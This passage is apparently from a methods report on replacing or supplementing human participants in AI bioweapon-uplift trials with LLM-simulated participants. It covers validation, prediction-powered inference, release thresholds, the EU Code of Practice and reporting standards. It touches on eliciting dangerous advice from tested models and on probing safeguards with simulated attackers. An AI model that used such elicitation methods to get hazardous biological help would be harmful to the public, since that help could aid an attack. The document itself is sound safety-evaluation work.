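Two simulators can produce the same score for one model under test and different scores for the next. The invented novice from earlier accepts 70% of a model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and gets 5% right when answering alone. With a model that is right half the time, such novices score 37%. A simulated novice that accepts 40% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones, but gets 30% right when answering alone, also scores 37%. It accepts too few of the model's answers and gets too many right on its own, and the two errors cancel out.

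Suppose the next model is right 90% of the time. The real novices' score rises to 65%, but the simulated novice's rises only to 54% because it keeps rejecting good advice in favor of its own answers. The simulation exactly matched the real novices' score with the old model, but it understates the improvement from the new one by 11 points.

The example assumes that people treat both models alike, but they may not. A newer model might explain its answers more clearly, or make its mistakes sound more convincing, and people may change their habits as they gain experience with AI. A simulator tuned to how people used models in 2025 would not reflect these changes.

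Changing the simulator model is just as risky. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave several models the same survey experiment about judging accuracy. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the effect sizes varied between models. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues that models could replace people in many prediction tasks under suitable conditions, but even it cautions that success on one set of prompts does not guarantee success on another. A designer should therefore keep the same version of the simulator throughout, which is easiest with an open-weight model, and repeat the validation after replacing it.

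If a simulation has matched the results of real people using both a weak and a strong model, it is much more trustworthy for a new model whose abilities lie between those two than for one that can do something neither could, such as watch a novice's work through a camera.

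## Using simulated participants alongside people

A simulation that is too inaccurate to replace people can still be useful in a trial with human participants. Before the trial, researchers can rehearse it with simulated participants to find faults in its design. Afterwards, they can use the simulated results to make the estimate from human participants more precise, provided they use the human data to correct the simulation's errors. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) consider uncorrected simulations suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them, in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

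### Rehearsing the trial

In a rehearsal, simulated participants go through the whole trial, from the first instruction to the final score. This can reveal a task that depends on a file nobody supplied, or a scoring program that gives zero to a right answer in an unexpected format. Such faults need fixing even if the simulated participants are nothing like novices. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a survey question with four incompatible readings is defective, no matter who came up with the readings.

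One system gives a draft study to 50 invented people, each with a short life story. An open-weight model answers the questions in each person's role and records its reasoning, and another model searches that reasoning for misunderstandings. One survey asked how often people had seen content made with AI. Some simulated respondents based their answers on how good they thought they were at spotting it, so the question measured perceived skill as well as exposure. The system also stops with an error if a study describes material that its organisers haven't supplied.

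Hazra and colleagues tested the system on a 112-question survey about misinformation. It reported 82 faults, while a model that read the survey without simulating anyone reported 34. A human pilot with six paid participants produced 103 criticisms of individual questions. Four of the paper's authors rated the criticisms from 0 to 3, and the averages were 2.44 for the simulation, 2.31 for the model that simulated no one and 1.53 for the human pilot. The first two averages did not differ significantly, but the simulation found 49 faults rated 2 or higher that the other model missed, while the other model found 11 that the simulation missed.

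Some of that advantage may not come from the simulated participants. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its criticisms and gave that model a list of known design errors, while the comparison without simulation used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The test is good evidence that a rehearsal finds real faults, but weaker evidence that a designer needs simulated participants to find them.

Twelve researchers then tried the system on their own studies. They reviewed 440 criticisms from the system and used 58% of them in a revision, though they lowered its severity ratings four times as often as they raised them. Four said using it took less time than reviewing the study alone, and five said it took more. One researcher was surveying women in Ethiopia. The simulation found, without any fieldwork, that her questionnaire asked people with no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. She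 had already seen similar problems in the field.

The designer of an uplift trial could ask simulated participants which materials they would request for each bench task and compare the requests with the inventory. Simulated participants could also submit blank, partial and very long answers to test the grading. But competence leakage can hide a fault in the instructions, because a capable model may supply a missing step from its own knowledge without mentioning the gap. Some real novices should therefore still try the instructions before the trial begins.

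### Why a rehearsal cannot set the expected success rate

A designer needs an expected success rate for each arm to decide how many people to recruit. A rehearsal with simulated participants produces these rates, but they are likely to be misleading. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. They also tended to exaggerate effect sizes.

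The number of people a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If a designer relies on a simulation that predicts twice the true effect, the trial will recruit about a quarter of the people it needs. Its chance of detecting the effect would then be about 29% instead of the planned 80%. The Active Site trial had too few successes because its planners were too optimistic. Simulated participants do no physical lab work, so their results could easily be too optimistic as well.

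Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. That is easier to defend for choosing between designs than for predicting rates. Even for choosing between designs, Hullman and colleagues warn that a simulated ranking is less informative than it appears. In one set of experiments they cite, simulated estimates had the right sign for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

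A simulation can still be better than no data. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, asked language models to predict how users of health apps would respond to different prompts and activities, for example while trying to quit smoking. They tested the predictions against real data from four studies and found them useful and about as good as those of human raters, though neither fully matched real behaviour. The best instructions varied by study and model, and adding a few examples was the only change that helped fairly consistently.

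A small human pilot could supply such examples, but it can't establish the success rate either, because it may easily have no successes. The designer should take expected rates from earlier human trials where they exist, and check whether the planned trial would still be informative if the true rates were half as high.

### How human data correct a simulation

Once a trial has human results, a designer can combine them with simulated ones using prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 to supplement a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) applied it to studies of human behaviour in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treating data from people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations".

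In an uplift trial, the designer would build a simulated counterpart for each of the n people in an arm, using background information and test scores collected before the trial. The counterpart does the same task in the same arm. The designer also runs N extra simulated participants who have no human partner. The estimated success rate for the arm is then:

estimate = Y + λ(F_N − F_n)

Here Y is the share of people who succeed, F_n is the share of their simulated counterparts who succeed, and F_N is the share of the extra simulated participants who succeed. The weight λ determines how much the simulation can change the human result.

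Suppose 20% of 75 people succeed, compared with 48% of their simulated counterparts and 52% of 1,000 extra simulated participants. The counterparts did slightly worse than the larger simulated group, which suggests that the 75 people were slightly weaker than usual. With λ = 0.5, the estimate therefore rises from 20% to 22%. The simulated participants succeed far too often, but the same excess appears in both F_N and F_n and cancels out, so it does not pull the estimate towards 50%.

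The cancellation works only if the extra simulated participants represent the same population as the people, and the designer generates all the simulated results in the same way. The organisers of Amazon's trial vetted many more people than they enrolled, so the organisers of a similar trial could base the extra participants' profiles on eligible people they did not enrol. If they chose at random which eligible people to enrol, the enrolled and unenrolled groups would be comparable.

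The designer must also finish building the simulator before using the human results. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of setting up simulated respondents and found that a few defensible choices could greatly change how closely the respondents matched human data. A designer who tried many settings and kept the one that best matched the 75 people would make the simulation look more informative than it is.

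### How much precision the simulation adds

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between each person's result and their counterpart's within the same arm. Write σ_Y² for the variance of a person's result and σ_F² for the variance of a simulated one. For any weight λ, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_F²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λρσ_Yσ_F/n

The term σ_Y²/n is the variance of the human result alone. The term with λ² is the noise that the simulated results add, and the last term is the noise they remove by tracking differences between people. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

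λ = ρ(σ_Y/σ_F) × N/(N + n)

Putting this weight back into the formula gives:

variance = (σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)]

Dividing n by the expression in square brackets gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people needed for the same precision without a simulation. The following table shows this for 75 people and 1,000 extra simulated participants. The margins of error assume a true success rate of 20%.

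| Correlation ρ | Effective sample | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful information) | 75 | 9.1 points |
| 0.3 | 82 | 8.7 points |
| 0.5 | 98 | 7.9 points |
| 0.7 | 138 | 6.7 points |
| 0.9 | 304 | 4.5 points |

Running more simulated participants would add little. At ρ = 0.7, even an unlimited number would raise the effective sample only from 138 to 147. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) found in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that 10 to 20 predictions for each human result give most of the gain.

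The original method always used a weight of λ = 1, which can make the estimate less precise than the human result alone. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the adjustable weight to prevent this. In the invented simulation from earlier, 10% of real people succeed without the model under test, but 50% of simulated ones do. Even if the counterpart of every successful person also succeeds, ρ cannot exceed 0.33. The effective sample would then fall from 75 people to about 26 with λ = 1, but rise to 84 with the best weight. The correction removes the bias that leaked knowledge causes, but it can't restore the information lost when so many counterparts succeed where their human partners fail.

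### Why a high correlation is unlikely

In practice the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and increased the effective sample to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which would make a group of 75 people as informative as about 85. Hullman and colleagues also cite Krsteski and colleagues, who found gains of up to 14% on two large social surveys.

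Better models could raise the correlation only so far, because people are partly unpredictable. The same person may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a novice whose cells die one week might succeed the next. Suppose half of an arm's participants each have a 20% chance of success and the other half have none. A simulator that predicted each person's chance perfectly would achieve a correlation of only 0.33, because it couldn't predict which participants in the first half would succeed.

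The problem is worse when few participants succeed. Suppose a simulator correctly identifies 80% of the people who will succeed and 90% of those who will fail. If half of all participants succeed, ρ is 0.70, and 75 people give as much precision as 139 would without the simulator. If only 5% succeed, as in the core sequence at the bench, ρ falls to 0.45 and the 75 people give as much precision as 92. Among 1,000 people, the simulator would then correctly predict 40 of the 50 successes but also predict success for 95 people who fail.

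Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real medical data. They wanted to estimate the share of skin images that showed melanoma, which was only 1.8%. Their best classifier ranked an image of melanoma above a harmless one 83% of the time, yet 10,000 predictions reduced the number of laboratory-confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. The method did much better at estimating the proportions of two common types of pancreatic cell, where 500 predictions reduced the number of expert labels needed from 785 to 325. In that case, one gene was enough to predict a cell's type almost perfectly. A novice's success in the laboratory is more like the melanoma case because it is rare and no single measurement is known to predict it as well as that gene predicts cell type.

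The correlation is also hard to measure when successes are rare. At a 5% success rate, an arm of 75 people will contain about four successes, so the estimate of ρ depends heavily on whether those four people's counterparts also succeeded. Chen and colleagues' formulas were least accurate for very small samples, especially those below about 25, and for small samples with very skewed results. The formulas also assume that results are independent, which is wrong if one person contributes several.

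A designer can get more from the method by analysing an outcome that varies more between people, such as scores on written tasks or Active Site's count of completed steps, which distinguishes participants who would all count as failures on the final outcome. But the corrected result would then describe average quality or progress, and a model can improve either without enabling anyone to finish.

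### Why each arm needs its own human data

Recruiting people only for the internet-only arm and applying the correction from that arm to both would be cheaper, but it assumes that the simulation has the same error in both arms. In the invented example where simulated novices asked expert questions, the internet-only arm matched people exactly, so the correction would be zero and the whole 40-point error in the AI arm would go into the uplift estimate.

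Even small prediction errors can bias a comparison between conditions. Hullman and colleagues explain that predictions can be right on average but slightly too high in one condition and slightly too low in the other. They cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were 90% accurate. Using those labels without correction biased the estimated relationship by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

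Van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* extends the mixed-subjects design to randomised trials. Their software, described in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), can estimate a separate weight for the simulated data in each arm. It uses some of the human data to choose the weights and the rest to calculate the result. If the simulation is informative in only one arm, the weight in the other falls towards zero and the estimate there comes to rely on people alone.

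If the groups are independent, the variance of the difference between arms is the sum of the two corrected variances. For a risk ratio, the arm with fewer successes usually contributes more of the uncertainty. If the true success rates are 10% and 20%, with 75 people in each arm, the human results alone would typically give a risk ratio of 2 with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.5. Adding 1,000 simulated participants per arm would narrow that interval to between 0.9 and 4.4 if ρ is 0.3 in both arms. If ρ is 0.7, the interval would narrow to between 1.1 and 3.7 and no longer include 1 (no effect).

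Unlike people, simulated participants can also take part in both arms with no memory of the other. Van Loon and Kanopka's software can use the difference between the two results, which helps when simulated participants who do well in one arm also tend to do well in the other. In an example with made-up data, 1,000 such pairs reduced the standard error for 200 people from 0.133 to 0.097, as much as almost doubling the number of people would. But the way they generated the data implies correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, much higher than the 0.35 from the moral dilemmas.

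Even with correlations that high, most of the money should go to people. For a $5,000 budget, where a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent, the software's guide recommends using 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, compared with 1,000 people without simulation. Human responses take up about 97% of the budget.

### Using the correction on the next model

A correction is valid for the model under test that people used. Applying it to a new model assumes that the simulation's error has stayed the same, which the old data can't test. The invented novice from the previous section matched people exactly with one model but was off by 11 points with the next. The first result would have justified a correction of zero, leaving the 11-point error in place. The confidence interval would not reveal this error, because it covers chance variation in the old data and not a change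 in how people use the new model.

*Validating language models as study participants* (2025) presents correction as an alternative to assuming that simulated participants who match people on some tasks will also match them on related ones. Correction avoids that assumption only when people have also done the new task or used the new model. Hullman and colleagues describe a related method that learns how the simulation's error varies with features of the person or situation. A designer could try to include features of the model under test, such as its benchmark scores, but would need human trials with many different models to learn the pattern. Applying that pattern to a model more capable than all of them would still require extrapolation.

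A developer with a new model must therefore recruit people again, at least for the AI arm. When simulated participants are plentiful, the method cuts the number of people needed by a fraction of about ρ². If ρ is 0.35, the correlation implied by the moral dilemmas, a trial that would otherwise need 75 people could use 66. If ρ is 0.7, it could use about 38. But using fewer people doesn't shorten a bench trial.

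A quick human check on the new model would save more time. With 25 people in the AI arm, 1,000 simulated participants and a correlation of 0.7, the estimate would be as precise as one from 48 people alone. At a success rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 11 points. The check could detect a very large change in novices' success rate but could easily miss a rise from 20% to 30%. It would also have to use a short written task to finish before a release.

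Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to measure a simulation's error might be just as satisfied using the human data alone. For a single small bench trial, they probably would be. A mixed design makes more sense for large written trials where success is common, because with hundreds of participants, even a 13% gain is equivalent to adding dozens more.

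## Reporting a simulated trial and using it in a release decision

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that make a model's release depend on whether its dangerous capabilities have crossed a threshold. The accuracy a simulated trial needs depends on whether the developer uses it to show that risk is low or to warn that it may be high.

### Two developers' thresholds

Gupta and colleagues, who ran Amazon's trial, find that most of these frameworks share three requirements. The users must be non-experts, the model must help them produce and use a weapon reliably, and it must give expert-level instruction that results in material uplift. Developers quantify these requirements differently. Anthropic's signal for Claude Opus 4.5 was a doubling of experts' average score, while Amazon's standard for material uplift includes a minimum gain of 10% of the scale.

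The same result can be above one of these two lines and below the other. Anthropic's ratio of 1.97 was just below the level it treats as a signal, but the gain was about a third of the scale, three times Amazon's minimum. This comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants and tasks, and Amazon's rule has further conditions.

If competence leakage lets simulated participants score above 0.5 without the model under test, no model can double their score. Amazon's minimum gain remains possible until they score above 0.9. A minimum difference in scores is therefore a safer threshold than a ratio for a simulated trial, though leaked knowledge can shrink the difference too.

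### Simulated participants in Amazon's framework

Amazon's threshold exceedance framework divides the question of uplift into separate criteria for the participants, the attacks and the model's contribution.

| Criterion | Amazon's rule | Result in biology | What a simulation could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Some training in the field, but no degree | 139 people qualified | No equivalent, because nobody can vet a simulator model for what it does not know |
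| Scope | Plans that cover the main stages of an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties | Same scenario for everyone | The same written scenario |
| Material uplift | A significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans | Not met | A first indication of the difference between arms |
| Expert-level instruction | Experts rate at least 10% of the sample as equal to teaching by someone with a PhD | 19% | Conversations to rate, if the questions are realistic |
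| Practical instruction | More than 70% of assisted plans involved scientific instructions, which a keyword search identifies | 96% | Conversations to search |
| Reliability | Experts' estimates of success exceed thresholds based on past real attempts | Not met | Plans to rate, though an agent wrote them |

Before Amazon concludes that a model provides uplift, the study must meet the conditions on participants and scope, and the model must exceed all the capability thresholds. A simulated trial fails the condition on participants, so it cannot establish uplift or rule it out under this framework. It could supply what Gupta and colleagues call a preliminary screening signal, which they distinguish from a confirmed finding of risk.

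Requiring a model to exceed every threshold prevents many false alarms, but underestimating a single measure is then enough to produce a finding of no uplift. Gupta and colleagues recommend a less strict test for mitigation, under which developers should add safeguards and retest before a broad release wherever they find material uplift or the model exceeds one of the other thresholds. Results in all four domains exceeded the two thresholds for instruction, so a literal reading of this recommendation would require mitigation in biology as well.

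The test for statistical significance also loses most of its value in a simulation. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. With 10,000 simulated participants per arm, a difference of one point is 3.5 standard errors from zero, which is highly significant. Only the 10% minimum would then prevent a trivial difference from counting.

A simulation might be more useful for improving the design of the human trial. For example, Amazon's study had no group that revised a plan without the model. Researchers could cheaply test this condition with simulated participants to help decide whether to include it in the next human trial.

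Simulated participants might also speed up retests. After finding uplift in the radiological scenario, Amazon trained the model on adversarial examples and updated its content filter, and the mitigated model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A developer could run the same simulated participants before and after such changes. But if they gave up at the first refusal, almost any new safeguard would look effective.

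### Showing that risk is low

A developer that cites a simulation as evidence of low risk is making a claim about people. Write S for the simulated uplift, T for the threshold, and G for the amount by which human uplift exceeds simulated uplift. The claim holds only if:

S + (highest plausible value of G) < T

Only a comparison with real people can put a limit on G. Suppose the threshold is 10 percentage points and the simulated uplift is 3. In an earlier validation, the simulation exactly matched a human trial in which 10% succeeded without the model and 20% with it. If that trial had 75 people per arm, its margin of error was about 11 points. The human uplift could then be as high as 14 points (3 + 11), so the developer has not shown that the risk is low. Reducing the margin to 7 points would take about 200 people per arm.

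Even then, the limit on G applies only to the model those people used. For a new model, the developer would need new human data or a good reason to think the gap has not grown.

A developer could instead make the simulation deliberately generous by giving the simulated participants expert knowledge, plenty of time and a version of the model without safeguards. If they still almost never produced a workable plan, novices probably wouldn't either, and uplift can't exceed the success rate in the AI arm. The simulated participants don't have to resemble novices for this argument to hold, but they must be at least as good as people at everything the task requires. The argument therefore fails for bench work and for any written task where people contribute something that the agents lack.

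A generous simulation is also likely to rule out risk for fewer models as they improve. The same happened with biology benchmarks, which helped companies rule out risk only until models began to beat experts on most of them, as Righetti notes in his account for METR.

### Raising an alarm

A simulation can be less accurate if it is used only to trigger extra safeguards or a human trial, as long as the developer doesn't do less when a model isn't flagged. Suppose a developer screens 20 models, two of which would give people uplift above the threshold. If the simulation flags 90% of models above the threshold and 30% of the others, it will flag about seven models, about five of them wrongly.

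If the developer had planned no human trials, following up these alarms would probably reveal both dangerous models. Five unnecessary bench trials at Active Site's cost would come to nearly $10 million, though testing several models in one trial would be much cheaper. But if the developer had planned human trials for all 20 models and cancelled 13 because the simulations raised no alarm, it would be using those 13 simulated results as evidence of low risk, and they would have to meet the stricter standard.

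False alarms also do harm when they lead to tighter safeguards, because biologists and students get more refusals to legitimate questions. Righetti separates deciding to start developing safeguards from deciding that they must now work reliably. An alarm from a simulated trial could justify starting development, which mainly takes engineering time. He suspects that recent classifiers for dangerous requests took months to build, and argues that early use lets developers reduce wrongful refusals. Restricting a released model affects all its users, so a developer who does this because of a simulated trial should treat the restriction as temporary until the trial has been run with human participants.

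That trial need not be set up from scratch. Righetti suggests that if evidence is needed constantly for a period, it might be worth running a continuous trial that keeps recruiting new participants as models appear. Researchers could then use alarms from simulated trials to help choose which model the next participants should use.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other appropriate methods, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

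The Code's examples of evaluation methods include "human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations, and/or proxy evaluations for classified materials". ("Model organisms" are AI models that researchers build to study a particular fault.) The passage doesn't specify what kind of simulation it means or state that one method may replace another. A developer may therefore submit a simulated trial as evidence, but the wording doesn't make it equivalent to a human trial. The list also doesn't require every developer to run a human uplift study.

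Other provisions would make an unvalidated simulation hard to defend. Evaluations must be at least state of the art and have internal and external validity, meaning that they measure the effect correctly and their results apply outside the test. Developers must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. A simulated attacker that asked worse questions than a real one would not meet this requirement. Evaluation teams need the resources to find refusals that artificially lower a capability estimate, which would include refusals by a simulator.

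Developers must add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and in setting it they must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. Simulated biology trials have no track record, which is a reason for a wide margin. If a later human trial contradicted the simulation, the developer would probably have to update its report to the EU's AI Office, because the Code requires an update when new developments undermine an evaluation's validity.

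The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five would be too few to check a simulation for competence leakage. If one transcript in ten contained leaked knowledge, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five did.

Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, lists human uplift studies as a separate kind of evaluation and defines them by AI's effect on a user's ability. A simulated trial can provide evidence about that effect only to the extent that its participants behave like real users.

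### What readers need to know

Two existing documents cover much of what a good report should contain, although neither was written for simulated participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks and adds preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Many interviewees considered planning tasks on paper "highly dubious as a proxy for realistic threat pathways", and these are the tasks simulated participants can do most easily.

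*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, none of which deals with simulated participants. The paper acknowledges that its framework still needs expert review and pilot testing. Developers can't apply the framework unchanged to simulated trials. For example, one guideline sets a stricter standard of statistical evidence than usual (p < 0.005) for new claims, but allows a less strict one for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 participants per group. A designer could reach that size by running one simulator 1,001 times per group, without the variety that 1,001 people would bring.

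In the table below, the middle column lists the items these documents already contain, and the right-hand column adds what a reader needs when the participants are simulated.

| Subject | Already in the guidance | Needed for a simulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Version of the model under test (both); its active safeguards (STREAM) | Version of the simulator model, when its training data ended, and any changes during the trial |
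| Participants | How the trial defined a novice, and participants' experience with AI (both) | The full participant specification, and how many different specifications the designer used |
| Arms | The AI tools provided (STREAM); conditions that are identical except for AI (trial guidelines) | Search tools, time and message limits in each arm, and any filtering of what the simulator sees |
| Refusals | Whether safeguards were on (STREAM) | Refusals in each arm, counted separately for the simulator, the tested model and any grading model |
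| Results | Effect sizes with confidence intervals (trial guidelines); what the sample is too small to show (STREAM) | Success rates in each arm, with an interval that treats repeated runs of one specification as related |
| Human validation | How well an automated grader agrees with human graders (STREAM) | The gap between simulated and real participants in each arm, the task and model used, and whether the designers had seen the human results |
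| Untested steps | Differences from the real threat (STREAM); situations where the result should not be applied (trial guidelines) | Every step that nobody carried out, and any success rate the designer assumed for it |
| Decision | What would have changed the conclusion (STREAM); whether the researchers registered their plan in advance (both) | Whether the result can lower concern, raise it or do both, and how many simulator settings the designer tried |

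STREAM already asks developers to say whether a benchmark can show that a model has a dangerous capability, that it lacks one, or both. It also asks which scores would count as evidence and when the developers chose them. Reporting the same details for a simulated trial would prevent a developer from running a simulation meant only to detect a dangerous capability and then presenting a negative result as proof of safety.

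To keep claims within the evidence, the trial guidelines offer a template that states the population, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the human outcome, the comparison group and the period. A simulated trial has no human outcome, so its claim needs a different form, as in this invented example: "In 1,000 runs per arm, using 50 participant specifications, access to the new model raised the simulated success rate on a written cloning task from 12% to 20%. With last year's model, the simulated rate in each arm was within 6 percentage points of the rate among 200 people. Nobody has compared the simulation with people using the new model, and nobody has carried out the plans."

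Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving those out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a national AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. In a simulated trial, the withheld material might include the participant specification, if it reliably gets dangerous advice out of the model under test.
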